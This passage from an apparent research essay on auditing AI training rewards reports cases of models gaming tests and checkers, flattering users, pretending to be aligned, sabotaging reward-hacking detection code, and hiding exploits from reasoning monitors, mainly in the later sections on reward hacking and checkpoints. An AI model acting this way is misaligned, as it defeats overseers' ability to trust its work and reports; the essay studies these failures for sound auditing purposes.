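- The planner maximizes reward, and the reward pays the robot for doing exactly what it does.
- The planner minimizes reward, and the reward deducts points for doing exactly what the robot does.
- The planner ignores the reward and simply produces this behaviour, and the reward is zero everywhere.

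Crossing a flowerbed earns points in the first explanation, loses points in the second and has no effect in the third. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule these out, because the second differs from the first only by two minus signs, and all three may be simpler than the truth, which has to describe both the robot's goal and the particular mistakes it makes.

When behaviour leaves the reward uncertain, a software auditor, unlike someone studying people, can run the robot again, change its situation and study how the company trained it.

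If the robot crosses the bed in 99 of 100 identical runs, the crossing was not a random error. But a faulty map would also make it cross every time, so the auditor should correct the map and see whether the robot returns to the path.

These tests are useful, but they don't answer the argument in its general form. The argument applies even to an observer who knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, and so already knows the result of any test the auditor could run. Someone could still explain every result by claiming that the robot was minimizing its reward.

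Evidence about training narrows the possible explanations much more than behaviour alone does. If the code shows that each training step adjusted the robot to increase its reward, the robot is very unlikely to be reliably minimizing that reward. If bed crossings also became more common from one checkpoint to the next, it is more likely that the reward influenced them. An auditor can sometimes obtain this evidence without seeing the reward function.

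For an audit of the training reward, this seems to answer most of the objection in practice. The training reward is also recorded, so someone with access could eventually check the auditor's answer, whereas nobody can look up a person's true preferences. But the reply relies on information other than behaviour, which is what the argument implies an observer needs. It also works less well for the agent's learned goal, which can differ from the reward used to train it. And an auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers has to take the facts about training on trust.

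### Small errors in the model of the agent

Even a sensible model of the agent will be slightly wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses how much such errors can distort the inferred reward.

A wrong value of β does little harm if the weights can all scale together, because their ratios stay the same. In the maximum-entropy example, the robot's crossings fit a β of 1 with losses of 1 point per minute and 3 per bed. An auditor who wrongly assumes that β is 0.5 will infer losses of 2 and 6, but the loss for a bed still equals the loss for 3 minutes. If the auditor has fixed the weight of a minute at 1 in advance, a wrong β can distort this ratio.

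Errors in the discount factor are more dangerous. Suppose that the robot's true discount factor is 0.99 per step, the auditor assumes 0.98, and crossing a bed takes one step. In the auditor's model, a pair of reward terms that adds 980 points on entry and deducts 1,000 on exit has no effect, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0, so a reward with the pair fits the robot's behaviour just as well as one without it. At the true discount factor, the pair amounts to a penalty of 10 points per crossing, so an error of 0.01 leaves the auditor unable to distinguish a missing penalty from a substantial one.

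An error about the probability of each result has the same effect. A reward of 900 points for a skid and −100 for staying on the path averages zero if the robot skids 10 percent of the time, but +10 if it skids 11 percent of the time. Skalse and Abate prove that with an error of either kind, however small, the common IRL models cannot guarantee a STARC error below 0.5, a distance at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

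These are worst cases, and both examples need enormous terms that almost cancel. Few engineers would write such a reward, and an auditor who assumes a single weight per flowerbed excludes it. According to the paper, restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward.

Ordinary rewards can still be sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose the robot earns 100 points on arrival and loses c points for a flowerbed at the start of the trip. Arriving after 10 minutes instead of 14 is worth 3.6 points at a discount factor of 0.99 per minute and 6.3 points at 0.98, so assuming 0.98 when the true factor is 0.99 raises the upper limit on c by more than three quarters. The comparison with the town's standard changes much less. A 30-minute delay loses 23.5 points at 0.99 and 37.1 at 0.98, so the penalty is at most 15 percent of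 the standard at 0.99 and 17 percent at 0.98. An auditor who expresses both the penalty and the standard as delays is therefore less exposed to this error.

Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward, but the change in the penalty can be too small to matter to an auditor. If crossing saves 4 minutes and β is 1, a robot that crosses 50.1 percent of the time has a penalty of 3.996, and one that crosses 49.9 percent of the time has a penalty of 4.004. A very slight preference for crossing and a very slight preference against it count as opposites under the STARC distance because it ignores scale. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their longer paper that the proof shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero.

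The choice of model of the agent also matters. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a plain-language account of the same two researchers' earlier work, reports that the assumption of a perfect agent is highly sensitive to error, while the exponential rule tolerates at least moderate error. In experiments, Chan and colleagues (2021) found that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that improving the model reduces them.

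Some agents don't discount by a constant factor. For example, a route planner with limited look-ahead gives full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later. If such a robot's reward deducts 30 points for a damaged flowerbed, but only when the gardener reports it at the end of the day, the robot will cross the bed as if there were no penalty, because the deduction lies beyond its planning horizon. Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their rewards to identify the best policy. An auditor who finds no sign of a penalty should therefore check how far ahead the agent plans.

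### Using several environments

The sensitivity to discounting can also help an observer identify the reward. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that if agents follow the noisy model with a bonus for varied choices, an observer can recover their reward up to a constant from their behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, as long as the reward is the same in both.

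The pair of terms that adds 980 points and deducts 1,000 has no effect on a robot with a discount factor of 0.98, but it would make a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 avoid flowerbeds. An auditor who could watch both robots would therefore know whether the reward function contained the pair.

Two environments are not always different enough for an agent's behaviour in them to determine its reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potential shaping to explain when they aren't. If shaping the true reward with one set of potentials in the first environment and another set in the second would produce the same new reward, that new reward fits the behaviour in both, so the observer can't rule it out.

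*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland et al., 2022) extends this approach to two or three agents that share a reward. It also covers two agents in the same environment with different discount factors. Changing only the discount factor wouldn't resolve the skidding robot example, because the two rewards have the same average as long as the chance of a skid stays the same. The auditor would have to observe robots trained on wetter or drier ground.

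These theorems require each agent to act almost optimally in its own environment. Moving a trained robot to a new town doesn't meet this condition, because its behaviour there may reflect what it learned in the old town more than the reward. The company would have to train a new robot for each environment with the same reward. A company willing to do that for an auditor could probably show the auditor the reward function instead. The method is more promising where a company has already trained separate versions of a product for different places, if the auditor can confirm that they all had the same reward.

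An auditor who can choose the environments depends less on luck. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish representational ambiguity, which no experiment can remove, from experimental ambiguity, which exists only because the observer has seen too few environments. They show that choosing the right environments eliminates experimental ambiguity, and that a small number is enough in one of the settings they study. They also argue that representational ambiguity is in some ways superficial, which seems right for an audit because it needs only the ratios between weights.

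*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a follow-up by Amin, Jiang and Singh, also uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity. Its goal is to infer a reward that still holds in new tasks, whereas most earlier work aimed only to copy behaviour in environments already observed. An auditor needs a reward that generalizes in this way, because a missing penalty often matters most in a situation that hasn't arisen yet.

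The other remedy is to limit the rewards under consideration. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a single environment can be enough to identify a reward exactly if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and no combination of those features can reproduce potential shaping or the cost that an active cap limits. An auditor who knows how the environment works can check this condition with a standard calculation.

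The condition fails when the feature the auditor is asking about is also the capped cost, a case auditors are likely to care about. For example, if the operators cap flowerbed crossings and the auditor wants to know the penalty for them, no amount of data from that environment will reveal it while the cap is active. The auditor has to ask for a robot trained without the cap, or with one loose enough that the robot doesn't reach it.

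## Harmful behaviour that the reward did not cause

An agent's behaviour depends on its reward, but also on the situations it encountered in training, the algorithm that updated it and the habits it had beforehand. Any of these other factors can produce a harm that seems to result from a missing penalty. If an auditor then blames the reward function, engineers will try to fix it when the fault is elsewhere.

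### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on it with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

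An auditor who applied IRL to the test levels would infer a reward for reaching the right-hand end and almost no reward for coins, when in fact the agent had been rewarded for coins and not for reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralization when an agent learns a goal that coincided with the reward only during training. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time.

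The same thing could happen with a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot's reward deducts 30 points for each flowerbed, which is exactly the town's standard, but every flowerbed in training has a white fence around it. The robot may learn to avoid white fences. In a district without fences, it might drive over the flowers to save 5 seconds, and the choice inequality would imply that the penalty is below 0.083 when it is really 30.

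A success rate can make an agent seem to pursue a goal that it doesn't. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59 percent of levels and kept moving right when it missed it. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.5 percent, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

This kind of failure can be corrected without changing the reward. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. An auditor can therefore test whether the reward is at fault by making the training more varied while keeping the reward fixed. If the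 harm stops, the reward was already sufficient to teach the agent to avoid it.

### A shortcut in the training questions

A bad habit can also increase reward because of the situations used in training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In separate runs, the suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time.

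The researchers then gave the models wrong suggestions. Models from the runs with at least 50 percent accuracy followed almost all of them. Models from the 10 and 25 percent runs, and models trained without suggestions, hardly responded to them.

A short calculation explains the pattern. Suppose a model can't do the sum and has to guess between four options. If the suggestion is right half the time, following it earns a reward on 50 percent of questions. Choosing one of the other three options earns a reward on a third of the remaining 50 percent, or about 17 percent. If the suggestion is right 25 percent of the time, both strategies earn a reward on 25 percent of questions, so the model gains nothing by agreeing.

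The reward was zero for every wrong answer, even if a user had suggested it. An auditor who saw the finished model abandon correct answers to agree with users would still probably infer a reward for agreement. The engineers could correct the model's behaviour by including more wrong suggestions in the training questions.

Soubki and colleagues call this process trait hitchhiking. A trait spreads because it tends to occur in answers that earn reward, even though the reward function doesn't measure it.

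### Rewards by coin toss

A reward can change a model's behaviour even when it is unrelated to what the model does. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of a reward of 1, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 points, from 49.4 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

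The model's style also changed. Before training, the model wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 percent of answers, although it could not run the code. After training, it did so in more than 90 percent.

For a rise from 65 to 90 percent, the log-ratio formula gives code a bonus of about 1.6β. This is larger than the flattery bonus in the earlier example, yet the true bonus for code was zero. The formula also gives correct answers a bonus of about 0.9β, compared with 1.3β for the model trained on correct answers. An auditor could easily conclude that the coin toss rewarded correctness about two thirds as much as the real reward did.

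Researchers disagree about why this happens. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can raise the probability of a word. The limit is a fixed fraction of the current probability. If the fraction is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a word with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Habits that are already common can therefore grow more in each update.

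Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a limit on the effect of clipping and argue that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal when rewards are random. They say it makes a model's answers more predictable, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

Another explanation is that Qwen models had already seen the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push the model towards recalling stored answers. This explanation is incomplete if Chen and colleagues are right that Llama and QwQ models also improve, but Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. Some researchers think that much of the effect comes from how the tests are run.

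*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model on meaningless strings of text, using random rewards that contained no information. The results still differed sharply depending on whether a mathematical instruction accompanied the strings, which shifts attention from the reward to the starting model and the prompt.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because a reward assigned by coin toss doesn't favour code under any of these explanations. Since the results differed between model families, a useful check is to train a model from a different family on the same reward. If the suspicious behaviour increases in only one of the models, the starting model probably has a lot to do with it.

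### Answers that grow longer

The training algorithm can introduce a preference of its own. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the experiments above. For each question, it samples a group of answers and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The standard version also divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

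Suppose that two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. Each wrong answer then has an advantage of −0.58. Each token receives −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but −0.00058 in one of 1,000 tokens. Training discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to become longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because short ones receive more encouragement per token.

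DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, wrote longer and longer answers during training. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that part of this growth may come from the training algorithm's division by answer length. The paper also found this division in several open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm, although the published formula does not include it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) offers some experimental support, since a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones.

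The size of the effect is uncertain. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it is minor in GRPO, because the contributions of correct and incorrect answers roughly balance within each update. According to the paper, the effect matters more in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with the probability of whole answers.

When the effect is large, it could mislead an audit. If the share of wrong answers longer than 1,000 tokens rose from 10 to 30 percent, the log-ratio formula would give a bonus of 1.35β for length, even though all wrong answers earn the same reward. An auditor might then report that the company rewards its model for making wrong answers longer.

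To check, the auditor can measure the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately. A reward for length should lengthen both, while the division by length pushes their lengths in opposite directions. A company can also retrain with a version of GRPO that leaves out the division and see whether the padding disappears.

### Habits from earlier training

Some behaviour is there before reinforcement learning starts. It may come from pretraining, when a language model learns to predict large amounts of text, or from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the imitation stage that usually follows.

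Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had gone through only these two stages. The results were very similar across a range of safety tests. One test measured how often the model cheated when asked to speed up a program. An auditor who blamed the reward for the production model's cheating on this test would probably be wrong, because a model trained without reinforcement learning behaved in much the same way.

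The researchers warn against applying this result to other model families, or even to future versions of Gemini. The comparison also does not rule out an indirect influence of reward. If an earlier model wrote some of the answers used for imitation, the reward used to train that model could have shaped them.

### Cheating that spreads

An exploit can also lead to harms largely unrelated to the flaw that allowed it. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, published in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on some of the company's real coding environments, where cheating was possible.

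The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and to pretend to be better aligned than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time.

This model's training reward scored only coding tasks and had no term that rewarded or penalized sabotage. An IRL audit might still return a positive weight for sabotage, which would lead the auditor to notice the missing penalty but wrongly conclude that the reward had encouraged the harm. The flaw was that the tests could be fooled, and preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misbehaviour.

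Another of Anthropic's remedies is even clearer evidence that the sabotage reveals little about the reward. The researchers changed the training prompts to present cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Two models can therefore train on the same reward and exploit it in the same way, while only one goes on to sabotage code.

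*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently replicated the main result in a simpler, open-source environment, with four or five training runs for each setting. Cheating again increased misaligned behaviour on other tests, and inoculation prompting again reduced it. Training the model on synthetic documents did not give the same protection, even though tests suggested that the model had absorbed the belief the documents were meant to teach.

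### Exploits that training never found

Conversely, a reward can be flawed even when the agent shows no exploit, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the agent tries. Each run by Soubki and colleagues sampled 12,800 answers. An exploit that appeared once in a million answers would have about a 1.3 percent chance of appearing at all in a run of that size.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic scoring. In one of them, researchers built faults into a program that checked arithmetic answers. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", the model learned to use the word and its real accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a working checker. When the model could trigger a false acceptance by opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. A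 model trained with a fault that worked only half the time did not exploit it, so an auditor who saw only that model's behaviour would have had no reason to suspect the checker.

Chance also affects whether a training run goes wrong. In another study from the survey, the same AI judge scored answers to mathematics problems in all 10 training runs, but 5 runs collapsed, mostly because the model started submitting empty answers that the judge accepted. In a third study, where a model could overwrite the tests that scored its code, only 2 of 8 runs with reinforcement learning alone led to cheating.

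The timing of an audit can also hide an exploit. The survey describes one training setup in which attempts to tamper with the scoring failed at first, became rarer, and later succeeded. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run could look better behaved than earlier or later ones.

### Exploits that the model stops mentioning

Many auditors look for exploits in a model's written reasoning, which sometimes describes a shortcut before the model takes it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning.

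Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of terms related to hacking, fell by 61 percent, while solution features associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often as before.

In effect, the reward penalized admitting to a shortcut more than taking one, so an auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. If the number of hacks grew in line with the features of the solutions, the number that the reasoning did not mention roughly quadrupled.

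*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The risk may differ between models. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. An auditor of such a model should look for exploits in the finished work, for example by running the submitted code on tests the model has never seen.

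### Retraining with the penalty added

To find out whether the lack of a penalty explains a harm, a company can add the penalty and train the agent again. Soubki and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for traits that spread by accident, though they haven't tested it:

new reward = old reward − λ × amount of the harm

The size of the existing penalty can be estimated from the value of λ needed to stop the harm. Suppose that crossing a flowerbed saves the delivery robot 4 minutes, worth 4 points. If the robot stops crossing once λ reaches 1, the reward must already have contained a penalty of about 3. If it stops only when λ reaches 4, the reward contained no penalty.

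This works only if the robot was crossing to gain reward. A large enough penalty will suppress almost any behaviour, including behaviour that the reward never encouraged. If Shao and colleagues had penalized code, their model would presumably have written less of it, but that wouldn't have shown that the coin toss favoured code. Similarly, the drop in refusals when Beigi and colleagues penalized certain features shows that the penalty works, but it is much weaker evidence of what caused the refusals.

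A control run helps show whether the reward caused the harm. The company trains another copy with the same prompts and algorithm but random rewards. If the harm grows as much as it did originally, the content of the reward probably didn't cause it. If it grows only with the real reward, the reward is at least part of the cause, perhaps through a shortcut in the training questions.

The auditor can do all of this without seeing the reward function, by writing a program that measures the harm and asking the company to subtract its output from the reward. The main obstacle is cost, since each value of λ and each control needs its own training run. A company could afford this for a small model, but few would repeat the full training of a frontier model several times for an audit. Starting from a late checkpoint is cheaper, but a habit that is well established by then may take longer to disappear.

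### Repeating the training run

Training involves chance, such as which answers the model samples. The random seed is the number that determines these chance events, and a company can change it while keeping everything else the same. If a harm appears with only some seeds, chance influenced whether training produced it. The reward may still be a cause, because it may have the same flaw in every run even if the model exploits it in only a few.

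Repeating runs is most useful for finding exploits that a single run missed. If an exploit appears in half of all runs, as with the AI judge, five runs have a 97 percent chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in only a quarter, the auditor needs 11 runs for a 95 percent chance. After ten runs without an exploit, the chance of finding one in the next run could still be as high as 26 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

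A harm that appears with every seed isn't necessarily caused by the reward. Langosco and colleagues got the same behaviour from their agents across several seeds because the coin was at the end of the level in all of those runs. More seeds would only have made an auditor more confident in wrongly blaming the reward, while varying the training situations would have exposed the mistake.

The auditor can run this test without internal access, using the finished models and the company's assurance that only the seed changed between training runs. The compute required rises in proportion to the number of runs.

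### Comparing checkpoints

An approach that takes less work is to compare the checkpoints the company saved during training. If the harm grew during reinforcement learning, the auditor can check which answers became more likely as it grew.

Soubki and colleagues do this with the Price equation, which George Price developed in 1970 to describe how traits spread under natural selection. For a trait that anyone can recognize from the answer itself, it is

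change in the trait's rate = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait gained more probability than the others. For example, if 10 percent of answers contain an insult and an update halves the probability of those answers, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the rate of insults falls by 5 percentage points.

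In the experiment with suggested answers, the total change in sycophancy calculated from the equation was within 0.033 of the measured value. The equation is exact in theory, so this mostly confirms that the researchers had sampled enough answers. They also point out that the equation describes the change between two past checkpoints and doesn't predict what will happen next.

The equation doesn't show that the reward caused the change either, because ω also reflects the algorithm and chance. To find out whether the reward was responsible, the auditor needs the reward that each sampled answer earned. Suppose long wrong answers gain probability compared with short wrong answers to the same questions, although both earned zero reward. The reward can't explain that shift, so the auditor should look at the algorithm.

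Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to measure such influences more systematically. Its method, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Auditors could eventually use it to estimate how much each pressure contributed, rather than relying on a general suspicion of the reward.

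Comparing checkpoints requires no new training. Soubki and colleagues scored about 2,000 short answers for each update. But the company must have kept checkpoints from during training, and the auditor needs those checkpoints, the probabilities they assign to given answers and, ideally, the rewards. Outside evaluators may receive only the final checkpoint, as METR's list for GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

### Inferring a reward while the agent learns

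Ordinary IRL assumes that an agent has finished learning. Alexis Jacq and colleagues, in *Learning from a Learner* (2019), instead use a series of policies from an agent that is still improving. They assume that each policy pursues the same reward better than the one before, and infer the reward from how the policies change.

Giorgia Ramponi and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), assume more specifically that the agent changes its internal parameters in whatever direction raises its average reward fastest. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, then

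change in parameters = step size × (effect of the parameters on each feature) × weights

The observer chooses the weights that best fit the recorded changes.

Such methods can extract information that the behaviour of a perfect, fully trained robot no longer reveals, such as whether the penalty c for a crossing that saves 4 minutes is 0 or 3. Suppose that early in training the robot crosses half the time, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of crossing at 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). With a step size of 1, one update raises θ by 0.25 × (4 − c). The robot then crosses 73 percent of the time if c is 0, but 56 percent if c is 3.

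The calculation is only as accurate as the auditor's description of the learning rule. An auditor who assumed that GRPO just follows the reward would mistake the effect of its division by length for a preference about length in the reward, just as with the finished model. The auditor also can't use updates to separate features that always coincided in training. In the original CoinRun levels, every step towards the coin was also a step towards the right-hand end, so even an observer who recorded all of training couldn't tell whether reaching the coin or reaching the end earned the 10 points.

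For a language model, the auditor would need checkpoints close enough together to show individual updates, the step sizes, and probably the model's parameters. A company that saves a checkpoint only every few thousand updates would have to rerun part of the training. The extra computation is modest compared with training many new models, but the auditor needs much more access than comparing outputs would require. A company that grants this access could usually provide the reward scores as well.

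## From the reward to the designer's priorities

Suppose an auditor has established that the delivery robot's training reward has no penalty for crossing flowerbeds. There are at least four possible explanations. The engineers may not have cared about flowerbeds (indifference), or they may never have thought of them (oversight). They may have wanted a penalty but had no sensor that could tell a flowerbed from a lawn. Or they may have weighed the damage against faster deliveries and preferred the speed (a deliberate trade-off).

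The reward function is the same in all four cases, so studying it won't distinguish them. If somebody had mentioned flowerbeds while the engineers were writing the reward, they would have added a penalty if they had simply overlooked flowerbeds, but not if they were indifferent to them. To judge which is more likely, an auditor can treat the reward as a choice the engineers made in particular circumstances, just as the robot's route was a choice between crossing the bed and taking the path.

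### A written reward as a choice

Inverse reward design (IRD), the method of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, does this formally. They developed it for robots that have to act on an incomplete reward, but an auditor can use the same reasoning:

1. The designer has an intended objective, with weights w*, and has some training environment M in mind.
2. For each reward that the designer could write, with weights w̃, the designer predicts how the robot would behave in M.
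3. The designer judges that behaviour by the intended objective and tends to write a reward that leads to good behaviour.
4. An observer who sees the written reward works backwards to the objectives that would have made it a sensible choice.

The third step gives the formula

P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β × w*·f̃)

where f̃ is the average of each feature when the robot pursues the written reward in M. This is the exponential rule again, with the designer in place of the robot, so β now measures how reliably the designer writes good rewards. The fourth step applies Bayes' rule:

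P(w* | w̃, M) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w*·f̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) is the sum of exp(β × w*·f̃) over every reward the designer could have written. It is hard to compute because each term requires working out how the robot would behave under a different reward.

Suppose the engineers chose between two rewards. Both deduct 1 point per minute, and one also deducts the town's standard penalty of 30 points for each flowerbed. On their test map, the robot needs 10 minutes if it crosses a bed and 14 if it goes round. It crosses under the first reward and goes round under the second. With β = 0.1, which describes rather careless engineers, the chance that they leave out the penalty depends on how much they really care about a flowerbed:

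| Engineers' own penalty | Value to them of crossing | Value to them of going round | Chance they omit the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −14 | 60% |
| 3 | −13 | −14 | 52% |
| 30 | −40 | −14 | 7% |

An auditor who started with equal probabilities for the three rows would end with about 50 percent for 0, 44 percent for 3 and 6 percent for 30. The omission is good evidence that the engineers did not share the town's standard, but it hardly helps the auditor tell whether they cared nothing for flowerbeds or cared a little and accepted the damage to save 4 minutes.

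### When an omission is no evidence

If the test map had no flowerbeds, the robot would have behaved the same way under both rewards. The engineers would then have been equally likely to write either one, whatever they thought of flowers, so the auditor's probabilities would stay at one third each.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects the robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, and her reward gives lava zero weight. The robot later encounters lava, drives through it and is destroyed. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour in the environment Alice had in mind, so the zero weight is no evidence about her values.

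"Inverse Reward Design" compares inverse reward design (IRD) to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that the others are not, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. That inference fails if the speaker had seen only a few of the apples. Similarly, an auditor can't infer from a missing penalty that the engineers considered a harm acceptable if they had never seen that harm.

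Being unable to measure the harm has a similar effect. Z(w*) covers only the rewards that the designer could have written. If the robot has no sensor for flowerbeds, none of those rewards includes a flowerbed penalty, so the engineers had to leave it out whether or not they cared about flowerbeds.

Even when a harm is present in the test environment, the lack of a penalty for it may not be evidence of the designer's priorities. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Alice writes a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). Her first reward counts only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight when she would have preferred a $7 nonstop one. She adds a penalty of 5 for each stop, the program switches to the $7 flight, and she considers the job done. When the program is given a new set of flights,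 it buys a red-eye, which her reward still doesn't penalize.

Alice never noticed the gap because the program never made that mistake after she fixed the stops. Engineers who adjust a reward by trial and error tend not to penalize harms that their tests did not provoke. An auditor should therefore ask whether the harm was possible during testing and whether the robot could have gained anything by causing it.

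The engineers also choose the test environment, which the formula takes as given. If the town is full of flowerbeds and they tested their robot on a map without any, the missing penalty is still not evidence about their priorities, but their choice of map may be.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD on simulated grids. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and lava made up 5 percent of the test maps. Their robot sampled objectives that fitted the written reward and planned for the worst of them. It avoided lava far more reliably than a robot that took the written reward literally, even when no feature identified lava and the robot worked from 50 raw measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier had to give lava one of those three labels.

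These results show that the reasoning can make a robot cautious. They give weaker support for using it in an audit, because no human designers took part. The researchers also acknowledge that their model of the designer is simple and leaves out systematic errors. A team that habitually forgets harms to bystanders might test its robot among flowerbeds, watch it cross them and still not think to add a penalty. IRD would then infer from the missing penalty that the team cares little about flowers.

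An auditor also has to supply the designer's β and the environments the designer had in mind. If β were 0.01 in the flowerbed example, engineers who fully shared the town's standard would still omit the penalty 44 percent of the time, so the omission would be very weak evidence that they didn't share it. Old test maps and simulation settings can establish the environments. No comparable record exists for β, although a team's other rewards may show how often it makes mistakes.

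### Asking the designer to compare bad options

*Active Inverse Reward Design* adds questions for the designer to answer. Alice has to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would make the program buy a $6 red-eye, and the other an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but picks the second reward. If the flights are otherwise alike, avoiding a red-eye must be worth at least $2 to her. This is the choice inequality applied to the designer.

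Comparisons between poor options are useful because a designer who only writes the best reward reveals nothing about how the others rank. With ten candidate rewards, a single choice has ten possible outcomes, while comparing every pair can produce any of 3,628,800 rankings. In simulations, asking designers about small sets of rewards chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions. The simulated designers answered according to the formula that the method assumes, so real designers would probably need more questions.

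An auditor could interview engineers by asking them to choose between a robot that crosses a flowerbed and arrives in 10 minutes and one that takes the path and arrives in 14. But engineers under investigation know which answer looks better, and even an honest answer describes what they would choose now, after hearing about the damage. I would trust such interviews more before a product's release, when the answers can still change the reward. Records of earlier choices are better evidence of the engineers' past priorities.

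### Weights behind public decisions

Economists have been inferring organizations' priorities from their decisions since the 1960s. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, the work began in 1965, when a graduate student at Berkeley asked McFadden for help with data on where California's highway department chose to put freeways. McFadden set out a method in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1975) and published the empirical results under the same title in 1976.

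The method looks for a decision rule that matches the organization's behavior. McFadden used it to test how the California Division of Highways compared costs and benefits, how it valued indirect effects, and whether political factors influenced its routes. As with an as-if reward, the rule can fit every route even if no official ever applied it.

*Political Preferences and Transport Infrastructure* (Fajgelbaum, Gaubert and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on such weights from the Californian high-speed railway that voters approved in 2008. It compares the planned stations with alternatives, such as moving a station to the next-largest urban area that lacked one. Rejecting an alternative that would have raised incomes but lost votes puts a lower limit on how much the planners valued votes, while rejecting one that would have gained votes but lowered incomes puts an upper limit on it.

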